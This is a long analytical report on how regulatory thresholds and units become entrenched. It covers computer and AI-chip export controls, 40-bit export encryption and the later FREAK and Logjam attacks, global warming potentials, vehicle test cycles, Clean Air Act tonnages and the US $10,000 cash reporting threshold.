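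One obstacle was that no replacement had been agreed on. GAO listed twelve ideas in 2000, some for new measures and others for different kinds of control. Officials could count processors, but the industry did not agree on what a processor was. They could use a standard speed test, but designers might build machines to do badly on it. They could tie the threshold to a published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically. The State Department said in 2002 that agencies and companies had been studying alternatives for more than 15 years. It dismissed one, an adjusted count of floating-point operations, as already known to be unacceptable to other governments.

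The statute was the other obstacle, because Congress had written both the unit and the number into it. In a letter printed with GAO's 2002 report, the Secretary of Commerce wrote that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. The statute also affected negotiations in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (33 at the time) that agree on common lists of controlled goods. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the group drop its MTOPS control on computers altogether. US officials replied that they could not support this, partly because the statute required them to use MTOPS.

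Both obstacles disappeared in 2005 and 2006. A US review found that the machines worth controlling were specialised ones, above all vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others, and gives the result in weighted teraflops (trillions of weighted operations per second). The new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a machine with ordinary processors. The Wassenaar states agreed to APP in December 2005, although it was much like the adjusted count of floating-point operations that the State Department had called unacceptable.

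Congress never changed the unit in the statute. Section 1211 of the 1998 act, as printed in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, an online edition of the US Code, still refers to MTOPS. In February 2006 the President sent Congress the report that the act required for a new level and used it to justify a level in the new unit. If the law permitted this in 2006, it had probably permitted it in 2001, so the statute kept MTOPS in use partly because of how officials read it.

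The 2006 rule also shows how easily a reform can leave old numbers in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that CTP no longer met national security objectives, but it kept the formula for certain controls on chips. It also kept a separate threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, for states that the government accused of supporting terrorism, and converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. Officials may have wanted a threshold that low because it amounted to a near-total ban. They had no such reason for a third number, an exemption from notifying Congress for machines of up to 500 MTOPS. Controls had started at 2,000 MTOPS since 1998, so the exemption covered nothing, and the Bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" it. This was an oversight rather than entrenchment in the sense used here, because no official had noticed the problem.

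APP is now 20 years old. The export regulations of August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still require it on licence applications for computers.

### Forty-bit encryption and what it left behind

For encryption, the US government used a simpler measure, the length of the secret key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. US law classed strong encryption as a munition. In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, agreed on quick export approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit was a compromise between companies that wanted to sell abroad and agencies that wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

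The 40-bit limit on keys in exported encryption soon left users with almost no protection. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit session from the Netscape web browser in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and five other specialists recommended keys of at least 75 bits for commercial use. The government relaxed the limit in stages. From the start of 1997 it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review.

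By then Netscape had built the limit into SSL, its protocol for encrypting web connections. In SSL, a browser and a server begin each connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. The choices included "export" options with 40-bit session keys and 512-bit public keys, so that software sold abroad could connect to American servers. The engineers who turned SSL into the internet standard TLS in 1999 kept these options. The 2006 version of the standard prohibited their use, but much software still contained the code.

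In March 2015 a team led by researchers at INRIA, the French national computer science institute, disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message to request export encryption. A server that still supported the option replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in many browsers made them accept it even though they had requested stronger encryption. The attacker could break that key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key until they were restarted, so breaking it once exposed many connections. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the one hosting the US National Security Agency's website.

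Two months later David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It used a flaw in the protocol itself, so even correctly written browsers were vulnerable. The server's signature on its half of the key exchange did not cover the choice of encryption method, so an attacker could switch the connection to the export version unnoticed. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory calculation on that number, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

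The weak options outlasted the rule that produced them by 15 years because repeal lifted a ban on strong encryption without requiring anyone to remove the weak kind, and nobody had much reason to do so. A website owner who switched off the export options might lose a few visitors with old browsers, while keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers always requested stronger encryption. Software makers left the options on by default for the same reason. Unlike QWERTY, which lasted because typists used it every day, export encryption lasted because almost no one used it, so it went unnoticed until attackers found a way to select it. Browser makers then ended the problem quickly. A handful of companies supplied most of the world's browsers, and once their updates refused short keys, it no longer mattered what an old server offered.

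### Thresholds for AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department returned to licensing exports by speed, now for the chips that train AI models. Its first rule applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the altered chips in China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and relied on total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the operations' word length in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992, just above the main licence level of 4,800. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and a dense chip needs a licence if it scores at least 1,600. The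 density measure addresses the problem that clusters had posed for MTOPS, because it stops a buyer from replacing a large chip with many small advanced ones.

These controls have so far avoided the worst problems of the MTOPS rules. The Bureau set the measures by regulation and replaced a failed one within a year, whereas replacing a failed measure took 15 years under the computer rules. But companies still design chips around the thresholds. Nvidia's H20 chip for China scored 2,368, just under a lower licensing threshold of 2,400. The government demanded a licence for it anyway in April 2025 and relented that summer. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also controlled models trained with more than 10^26 operations, rationed most countries' chip imports by total processing performance, but the department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau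 agreed to consider licences case by case for sales to China of chips scoring below 21,000, provided that their memory was not too fast. That ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 threshold that still determines which chips need a licence. The Bureau has thus relaxed its policy by adding a second threshold without changing the first, which is also how the 6 MTOPS threshold outlasted seven increases in the level above it.

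## Emissions rules: test cycles, warming potentials and statutory tonnages

Presidents could raise the US export threshold for computers, but officials took 15 years to replace the unit it was measured in. Environmental regulators have had trouble changing both units and thresholds. Climate treaties convert methane into carbon dioxide at a rate that scientists first published as an illustration. Car regulators in Europe and the United States relied for decades on laboratory driving cycles that were much gentler than ordinary driving. The US Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year, amounts that became unworkable once the law covered carbon dioxide.

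### An exchange rate between gases

A government that wants to cut greenhouse gases cheaply has to know how much a tonne of methane matters compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The usual answer comes from the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100. It adds up radiative forcing, the extra heat that a gas traps, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. For a time horizon of H years, the potential of a gas x is

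GWP = ∫₀ᴴ aₓ cₓ(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a_CO₂ c_CO₂(t) dt

Here a is the forcing from one extra unit of the gas in the air, and c(t) is the amount still there t years after one kilogram is released. The first integral is the total heating from that kilogram over H years, and the second is the same total for a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

The choice of H matters because methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, while much of the carbon dioxide released stays in the air for centuries. The table's current figures come from *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021), published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Heating is in picowatt-years per square metre for each kilogram released.

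| Horizon | Heating from methane | Heating from carbon dioxide | Methane's GWP | IPCC's estimate in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 | 63 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 | 21 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 | 9 |

Methane does nearly four-fifths of its heating in the first 20 years, while the total heating from carbon dioxide keeps growing. If a trading scheme let a company emit 50 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide for preventing the release of one tonne of methane, the trade would reduce heating over 20 years, when a tonne of methane causes as much heating as 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would increase heating over 100 years, when the equivalent is only 28 tonnes.

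### How an illustration became a treaty rule

Global warming potential first appeared in an IPCC assessment in 1990, in *Radiative Forcing of Climate*. Governments already used a similar index for chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and the IPCC's scientists thought a counterpart for greenhouse gases would be useful. They wrote that no method had universal acceptance and that they had adopted a simple one "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept". They called their figures preliminary and their three time horizons "candidates for discussion" with no special significance, though they suggested that a century or more might suit the study of sea-level rise, and a few decades the study of short-term effects.

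In 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) decided that countries could use warming potentials in their emissions inventories, and that those who did should use the 100-year values. Two years later the Kyoto Protocol committed industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions of six gases or groups of gases by at least 5 percent from 1990 levels in 2008–2012, which required a common unit for adding the gases together. A separate decision in the record of the Kyoto conference, UNFCCC (1998), states that the potentials should cover 100 years but gives no reason for choosing that period. Countries could also report other horizons "for information purposes only".

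Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol required the parties to review global warming potentials regularly, but a revised value could apply only to commitments adopted afterwards. Without that limit, a country could have met its target one year and missed it the next because scientists had re-estimated the effect of methane. The limit also slowed updates, so Kyoto accounting valued methane at 21 until the first commitment period ended in 2012, although the IPCC had raised its estimate to 25 in 2007.

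Governments have updated the values twice but have never changed the 100-year horizon. The law did little to stop them, since the horizon was set only by a conference decision, which another conference could replace without amending the treaty. Keith Shine, who led the writing of the 1990 chapter, offered a different explanation in a 2009 article whose opening appears in Beef Central's *Scientific papers highlighting problems with GWP100* (2024). He suspected an "inadvertent consensus", in which the IPCC and the policymakers each thought the other was content with the measure, so neither pressed for a full study of the alternatives.

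Shine (2014), in *Historical Overview and Background*, a talk to climate negotiators, counted about 20 gases with published warming potentials in the IPCC's first report, 40 in the second, 90 in the third and 100 in the fourth. Of these reports, only the fourth, in 2007, discussed an alternative measure, and it gave no values for it. At the time of Kyoto, the global warming potential was therefore the only measure the IPCC had assessed. Shine saw no compelling scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other horizons, called the choice "arguably" an "accident of birth", and wondered whether the negotiators had simply picked the middle of three options. The research group Climate Analytics describes the choice more favourably in *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement*, as a balance between short-term and long-term effects. Both accounts may be true, since negotiators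 seeking a balance could easily have settled on the middle option.

Officials were slow to recognize the problem. An IPCC expert meeting in 2009 concluded that global warming potential was not designed for a particular policy goal and that other measures might suit some goals better. According to UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, the convention's scientific advisory body accepted this in 2011, and also that GWP100 had limitations for short-lived gases. The Kyoto parties then asked that body to assess the choice of measure for a third commitment period. In 2016 it postponed the work until governments began discussing such a period, and they never did.

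### The case for 100 years, and the alternatives

The global temperature change potential (GTP), one of the main alternatives to GWP100, compares how much warmer each gas leaves the Earth at the end of the time horizon and ignores the heating along the way. By this measure, methane counts for only about 5 times as much as carbon dioxide after 100 years and 11 times as much after 50. A "dynamic" version shortens the horizon each year as the date of peak warming approaches, so methane's weight rises over time.

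Another measure, GWP*, accounts for methane's decay. Methane from a steady source eventually decays as fast as it is emitted, so its contribution to warming stays roughly constant, whereas carbon dioxide from a steady source keeps accumulating. GWP* therefore equates a lasting change in the yearly rate of methane emissions with a single release of carbon dioxide. Under a measure of the same type in the IPCC's tables, emitting one extra kilogram of methane every year has about the same effect on temperature after a century as releasing 3.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide once.

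The choice between GWP100 and GWP* would shift a great deal of responsibility from some emitters to others. Beef Central, which collected the papers critical of GWP100, is a news site for the livestock industry, and cattle are a large source of methane. Under GWP*, a country whose herds emit a little less each year counts as causing no additional warming, and a country that cuts faster scores negative emissions. UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023) summarises the objection from IPCC experts that methane has already warmed the Earth by about 0.5 °C, and that a large emitter that holds steady still keeps the planet warmer than it would be if the emissions stopped. GWP* would, by contrast, assign high emissions to a country with a small but growing herd.

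The same workshop heard a good case for keeping GWP100. Modelled plans that use it to hold warming to 2 °C or less come within a few percent of the lowest possible cost. Dynamic GTP might save a few percent, but only if emitters could plan around a rapidly changing weight for methane. GWP100 is also consistent with discounting future damage at 3 to 5 percent a year, while a 20-year horizon implies a rate above 10 percent. The IPCC's experts acknowledged that these advantages are partly luck. One possible reason, according to research described in SMURPHS's *New use of global warming potentials*, is that GWP100 in effect compares the warming that gases cause 20 to 40 years after their release. In 2023 the experts expected warming on a path to 1.5 °C to peak in about 27 years, which falls within that range.

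Changing the measure would also change the meaning of every target expressed in it. If a country balances its remaining emissions against removals using GWP100, temperatures slowly fall, provided that it cuts carbon dioxide more strongly than methane. With GWP*, they stay about level. A government could therefore switch to GWP* and still keep its "net zero" promise as worded, but the climate would be warmer than it had promised.

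In November 2022 the parties decided to keep the 100-year horizon for reporting under the convention. They adopted the values from the IPCC's fifth report, which put methane at 28 times carbon dioxide, and made them compulsory by the end of 2024, eleven years after that report. Countries may also report figures in other measures, such as GTP. Negotiators are due to return to the subject in 2027 and must consider by 2028 whether the values need updating. By 2011 GWP100 met the test for entrenchment fairly well, since officials admitted its limits but did not change the horizon. It fits less well today, because governments have since had a comparison with the alternatives and reasons to prefer the 100-year horizon.

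### The American test of 1975

Congress fixed a vehicle test in law even more firmly. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 set average fuel economy standards for each manufacturer. Its testing provision, now section 32904 of title 49 of the US Code, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to measure passenger cars by the procedures it used for model year 1975, or by others that give comparable results. The EPA must weight city driving at 55 percent and highway driving at 45 percent.

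In these tests a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. The city pattern, which imitates a commute in Los Angeles, never exceeds 57 miles an hour, and the highway pattern never exceeds 60. The air conditioning stays off and the laboratory is at a mild temperature, so cars use more fuel on the road than in the test. Regulators have usually assumed that real fuel economy is about 20 percent lower than the test result.

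Congress had a reason to freeze the procedure, because the same Act set a standard of 27.5 miles per gallon and a tougher test would have tightened that standard without a vote. The freeze has the same purpose as Kyoto's rule that new warming potentials apply only to later commitments, but it has no end date. It also does not meet the first condition for entrenchment, because Congress never treated the procedure as provisional.

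The same section exempts the labels on new cars, which let the EPA change how it calculated their figures. From the 1985 model year it reduced the city figure on the label by 10 percent and the highway figure by 22 percent. From 2008 it based the label on three further tests as well, covering faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather. Every new car therefore has a lower fuel economy figure on its label than the one used for legal compliance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an independent non-profit research group, found that the American label gives a very accurate picture of average consumption, according to a statement in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*.

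The EPA had to work around the test when calculating the legal figure. Since model year 2017 it has let manufacturers claim extra credit for devices that save fuel on the road but not in the laboratory, such as glass that keeps the cabin cooler. The 1975 provision is still in force, and the test still determines compliance with the fuel economy standards for cars, but in 2025 Congress reduced the penalty for missing those standards to zero.

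### Europe's driving cycle

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) began in 1970 as a test of exhaust pollution in city traffic. Regulators added a faster section around 1990. The whole cycle covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, an average of about 34 kilometres an hour. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the time, and the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres an hour. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) points out that the cycle was not designed to measure average fuel consumption. The European Union nevertheless used it in 2009 to set binding limits on carbon dioxide from new cars, with fines for manufacturers that exceeded them.

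The gap between the test and the road then widened quickly. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compiled data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including company fleets, car magazines and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record their fuel purchases. It calculated the difference between each car's real and official emissions as a percentage of the official figure. The table combines these results with the 2014 figure from the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT* and the 2015 estimate from *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the research.

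| Year | Gap across sources | Gap on Spritmonitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | 7% |
| 2010 | – | 21% |
| 2011 | – | 24% |
| 2014 | 38% | – |
| 2015 | about 40% | – |
| 2016 | about 39% | – |
| 2017 | 39% | 37% |

Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, so the size of the gap is less certain than its growth. Tietge and colleagues reasoned that any bias would be about the same each year, and every source showed the same rise.

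Official average emissions from new cars fell by 30 percent between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. After adding the gap between official and real-world emissions, the fall was only 10 percent, from about 184 to 165 grams. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* likewise estimates that the gap cancelled two-thirds of the improvement. Tietge and colleagues estimated that the gap cost an average driver about 400 euros a year in unexpected fuel bills. Governments that taxed cars by their official emissions also lost revenue. ICCT calculated that Germany lost well over 240 million euros a year in ownership tax on a single year's sales.

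Most of the methods carmakers used were legal. Before the laboratory test, engineers measured a car's resistance by letting it roll to a stop on a track, and they could choose a smooth track, pump the tyres hard and tape over gaps in the bodywork. They could start the test with a full battery so the engine did not have to charge it. They could also declare a figure up to 4 percent below the one they had measured. Systems that switch off the engine when a car stops did especially well because the cycle included so much standing still. The review estimated that margins in the certification procedure contributed between 10 and 20 percent to the gap. In a separate case, which US authorities exposed in 2015, Volkswagen committed a crime by using software that recognised a test and cut nitrogen oxide emissions only while it lasted.

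Two observations suggest that carmakers were designing for the test, much as AI developers can train a model to score well on a benchmark. Official figures improved by about 1 percent a year before the limits and by 3 percent a year afterwards. The ICCT also found that the gap between a model's official and real-world figures tended to jump when its maker redesigned it. A redesign gave engineers a new chance to fit the car to the test cycle, but it would not have changed drivers' habits.

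### What the new test cost and achieved

European lawmakers knew by 2009 that the cycle needed attention, and that year's regulation on carbon dioxide required the European Commission to review the measurement procedure by 2014 and propose changes so that it reflected real emissions. United Nations working groups were already writing a replacement, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), and finished the main text in 2014. The EU required it for new types of car from September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. The NEDC meets the test for entrenchment for most of the years between 2009 and 2017, although many countries spent part of that time agreeing on a replacement.

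The WLTP lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres an hour. It closes some old loopholes, for example by counting the weight of optional equipment. The change caused a brief but severe disruption. Carmakers could not get every model through the new test in time, and dealers registered large numbers of old models before the deadline. EU registrations rose by 31 percent in August 2018 from a year earlier, then fell by 23.5 percent in September. Volkswagen stored unapproved cars at Berlin's unfinished airport.

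EU law kept using the old NEDC test cycle after laboratories had moved to WLTP. The EU had defined its limit for 2020 and 2021, 95 grams per kilometre, in NEDC terms, so officials used a computer model to convert each WLTP result into an NEDC figure until the end of 2020. For 2021 they instead converted each manufacturer's target into WLTP terms, using the ratio between its WLTP and NEDC results. This method gave manufacturers a reason to exaggerate their WLTP emissions in 2020, because a higher starting point would make later percentage cuts easier. In 2018 the Commission found that declared values were on average about 4.5 percent higher than measured ones, and the EU changed the law to rely on the measurements.

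The ICCT expected the WLTP to halve the gap, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), and this proved about right. New cars in the EU now carry meters that record their fuel use. In its first report on these data, in 2024, the Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24 percent more than their official figures and diesel cars about 18 percent more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, because the procedure assumed that owners charged them far more often than they did.

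The ICCT's researchers also warned that new loopholes might let the gap grow again. The Spritmonitor records suggest that it has grown, from about 8 percent for cars built in 2018 to 14 percent for those built in 2022. The WLTP remains the legal test, but since 2025 the EU has been lowering the share of electric driving it assumes for plug-in hybrids. Officials can also use the meters for a yearly check, which they never had for the NEDC.

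### One hundred tons and 250 tons

The US Clean Air Act's thresholds worked well until the list of pollutants changed. In 1977 Congress required a permit before anyone could build or substantially alter a "major emitting facility" in an area with clean air. A plant in one of 28 listed industries is major if it can emit 100 tons a year of "any air pollutant", and any other facility is major at 250 tons. Builders must use the best available technology to control each pollutant that the Act regulates. In 1990 Congress added operating permits, generally for sources that emit 100 tons a year. Only large industrial plants emit that much sulphur dioxide or soot.

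In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases fit the Act's general definition of an air pollutant. The EPA then set greenhouse gas standards for cars, and concluded that from January 2011 the permit rules would automatically apply to these gases too. But an ordinary boiler that heats a large building can emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The EPA estimated what would follow if it applied the tonnages as written:

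| | Before | With greenhouse gases at 100 and 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Annual cost to permit authorities | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Facilities needing operating permits | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Annual cost to permit authorities | $62 million | $21 billion |

In June 2010 the EPA issued the Tailoring Rule, which replaced the statutory tonnages for greenhouse gases. During the first half of 2011, only facilities that already needed a permit for another pollutant had to control greenhouse gases, and only if they emitted at least 75,000 tons a year in carbon dioxide equivalent. From July 2011 a new facility needed a permit for greenhouse gases alone if it could emit 100,000 tons a year, a thousand times the Act's lower threshold. The agency chose this level because permit offices could handle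 it. It expected about 900 more construction permits a year and planned to consider lower thresholds later.

The EPA argued that Congress could not have intended the absurd results of applying the tonnages literally, and that no agency could issue so many permits. Industry groups and several states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* in June 2014. The statute stated the thresholds as plain numbers, and Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that an agency has "no power to 'tailor' legislation to bureaucratic policy goals" by rewriting unambiguous terms.

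The Court blamed the absurdity on the EPA's reading of a different term, "any air pollutant". The agency had long taken that phrase in these programmes to cover fewer substances than the general definition does. It could have left out greenhouse gases when deciding which facilities were major, and the statutory tonnages would then have stayed workable. Four dissenting justices, led by Justice Breyer, agreed that the literal result was absurd but would have read an exception for small sources into the law, which would have kept large emitters of carbon dioxide covered even if they emitted little else. The majority thought that an agency with the power to pick its own exceptions would decide for itself which of millions of sources to regulate, a choice that belonged to Congress.

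A wider majority, seven to two, let the EPA require greenhouse gas controls at facilities that already needed a permit for another pollutant. Those facilities produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from US stationary sources, and the others that the rule would have reached produced only about 3 percent more, so the EPA lost little in practice. The legal principle matters more to people who draft statutes, because an agency cannot correct a number in the law even when applying it would be absurd. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court further narrowed agencies' discretion by telling judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

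In 2015 the EPA deleted its substitute threshold of 100,000 tons but kept its substitute of 75,000 tons as the point at which a facility that needs a permit anyway must control greenhouse gases. The Court had said that the agency could exempt trivial amounts but had not justified 75,000 tons on that ground. In October 2016 the EPA proposed a rule that would have supplied the justification, but never completed it. The 75,000-ton threshold meets the test for entrenchment better than the figures in the Act do, because the agency adopted it as a temporary measure to spare permit offices and kept it after the Court found that reason insufficient.

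The amount of methane that reaches the 75,000-ton threshold has fallen, because the EPA calculates carbon dioxide equivalent with GWP100 and has raised the value it uses for methane. A plant that emitted 3,000 tons of methane a year counted as 63,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2010, when the agency valued methane at 21 times carbon dioxide. The same emissions counted as 75,000 tons when the value rose to 25 in 2014, and as 84,000 tons when it rose to 28 in 2025. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, along with the car standards that had brought carbon dioxide into the permit programmes. Congress has never changed the 100- and 250-ton thresholds, which still apply to sulphur dioxide, soot and the other pollutants for which it chose them.

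## Financial rules: capital ratios, cash reports and bank size limits

The Clean Air Act's tonnages became unworkable when the list of pollutants changed. A dollar threshold can become outdated even without such a change, because prices rise while the number stays the same. In the 1970s the United States created two reporting duties with fixed dollar amounts, one for cash transactions and one for company mergers. In 2000 Congress tied the merger amount to the size of the economy. The cash amount is still the $10,000 that the Treasury chose in 1972.

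### A fixed threshold and an indexed one

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to rules requiring banks, casinos and money transfer businesses to report large cash transactions, so that investigators can trace the proceeds of crime. Congress wanted the reports to be highly useful to law enforcement, and it let the Treasury set the reporting threshold. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that the Treasury had never adjusted the threshold for inflation. Meanwhile, the requirement had spread to more kinds of business, and since 1987 banks have had to add up a customer's transactions over a day.

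The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the competition authorities before a large merger and wait while officials examine it. The lowest deal value that could trigger this duty stayed at $15 million for 24 years. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million, slightly more than inflation alone would have. Congress also told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the figure every year from 2005 in line with gross national product.

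The table's filing counts come from GAO, including its *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), and, for 2025, from a letter by two chairmen of the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The third column adjusts $10,000 in 1972 money to each year's consumer prices.

| Year | Cash threshold | 1972 threshold at current prices | Cash reports filed | Merger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $10,000 | about $15,600 | – | $15 million |
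| 2002 | $10,000 | about $43,000 | 12.9 million | $50 million |
| 2006 | $10,000 | about $48,000 | over 15 million | $56.7 million |
| 2023 | $10,000 | $72,880 | 20.9 million | $111.4 million |
| 2025 | $10,000 | about $77,000 | about 21.5 million | $126.4 million |

The merger threshold reached $133.9 million in 2026. It has gone down twice, in 2010 and 2021, because the economy had shrunk the year before. No official had to propose or defend any of these changes, because the law requires the Commission only to calculate the new figure.

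Inflation is probably only one reason for the growth in cash reports. Software now adds up a customer's separate deposits more reliably than tellers did, which increases the number of reports, while the shift to card payments reduces it. But inflation has also changed the kind of transaction the rule covers, since $10,000 would have bought several new cars in 1972 and now buys a used one.

### Who reads the cash reports

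GAO counted more than 167 million cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them through the database of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Several agencies also download the data into their own systems. Across those systems and FinCEN's database, agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023. These figures only roughly measure how many reports agents read, because an agent can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read parts of a report in search results without opening it.

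The unread reports cost about $3.40 each, going by FinCEN's own figures. Some bankers put the cost between $10 and $81, because managers and compliance staff check what the teller has entered. The 20.9 million reports of 2023 would have cost about $70 million in total on FinCEN's figure and $1.7 billion on the highest estimate.

Police and prosecutors want the threshold left alone. In a survey of the 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, GAO estimated that 96 percent had used them within three years, 76 percent thought a higher threshold would harm their work, and 52 percent thought a lower one would help. Officials also argued that the reports are useful even when nobody reads them, because criminals who know the threshold split their deposits to stay below it. The splitting leads banks to file suspicious activity reports, which agents open far more often. Homeland Security investigators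 added that a new figure would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the limit, which makes the threshold's fifty years without change an argument for keeping it.

The most detailed supporting numbers come from the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators. In their *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 66.8 percent of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report, and 46 percent had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. The Independent reported a similar result for the previous three years, when about 67 percent of the agency's cases involved a cash report below $40,000.

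These shares measure how often small reports turn up in the files of people under investigation, not how many cases would fail without those reports. About 80 percent of the main subjects in 2025 also had a suspicious activity report, and only about 1 percent of the agency's investigations began with a cash report. In GAO's survey, an estimated 90 percent of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, 64 percent with similar efficiency and 26 percent with less.

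Raising the threshold, as bankers propose, would discard used and unused reports in nearly the same proportion. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65 percent, and a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut it by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. But agents opened 2.2 percent of the reports below $50,000 and 3.4 percent of those above it, so the amount of cash is a poor predictor of whether a report will be useful. Other features predict use much better. Agents opened more than half of the reports that named over 50 people or businesses, and under 2 percent of those about restaurants and petrol stations. GAO therefore recommended that FinCEN study which reports go unread, and then either raise the threshold or exempt more customers.

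The threshold also creates a crime called structuring, which means deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid a report, and the government may seize the money. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, audited such seizures after the tax investigators announced in October 2014 that they would stop seizing money from legal sources. As prices rise, more shopkeepers with ordinary takings come close enough to the threshold to be tempted to split their deposits.

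### Fifty years of reviews

Officials have long known about the excess. GAO's *Money Laundering*, an audit from the 1990s, concluded that the volume of reports could fall substantially without harming law enforcement. An advisory group considered a higher threshold in 2004, and FinCEN asked users of the reports about one in 2019, but neither led to a change. A law that took effect at the start of 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report to Congress by January 2022. In December 2024 FinCEN accepted GAO's recommendations and said it would address them in that review, which was then almost three years late.

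In 2025 FinCEN lowered the threshold for one group of businesses. A March order required money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the order, reports in *Federal Government Reissues Federal Cash Surveillance Order; IJ Lawsuits Will Continue* (2025) that FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 when it renewed the order that September. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports that the $1,000 threshold still applied to some businesses in Texas and New Mexico in 2026.

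Congress has been considering raising the cash threshold to $30,000. America's Credit Unions' *NDAA amendment needed to reduce compliance burden on credit unions* describes an attempt to add the increase to the annual defence bill in September 2025, and a bill with the same figure reached the U.S. Senate (2025) in October. The House version would make the change within 180 days and adjust the threshold for inflation every five years. Its sponsor expects it to cut the compliance burden on banks and credit unions by 60 to 80 percent (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). It passed the committee in January 2026 by 30 votes to 24, according to ICBA (2026), a community bankers' association, and went to the full House in March. A $30,000 threshold would restore about two-fifths of the 1972 value, and indexing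 would then keep it at that lower value.

FinCEN could have acted without Congress. When it proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes in 2026, it left the threshold out, and the two committee chairmen wrote in June that they were "deeply disappointed". Their letter wrongly presented a higher threshold as GAO's recommendation, when GAO had offered it as one of two options. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reported that FinCEN's director told members of Congress in July that senior Treasury officials might still raise the threshold. In September, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) quoted the Treasury Secretary as saying much the same, and that the new threshold might depend on how long a bank had known its customer.

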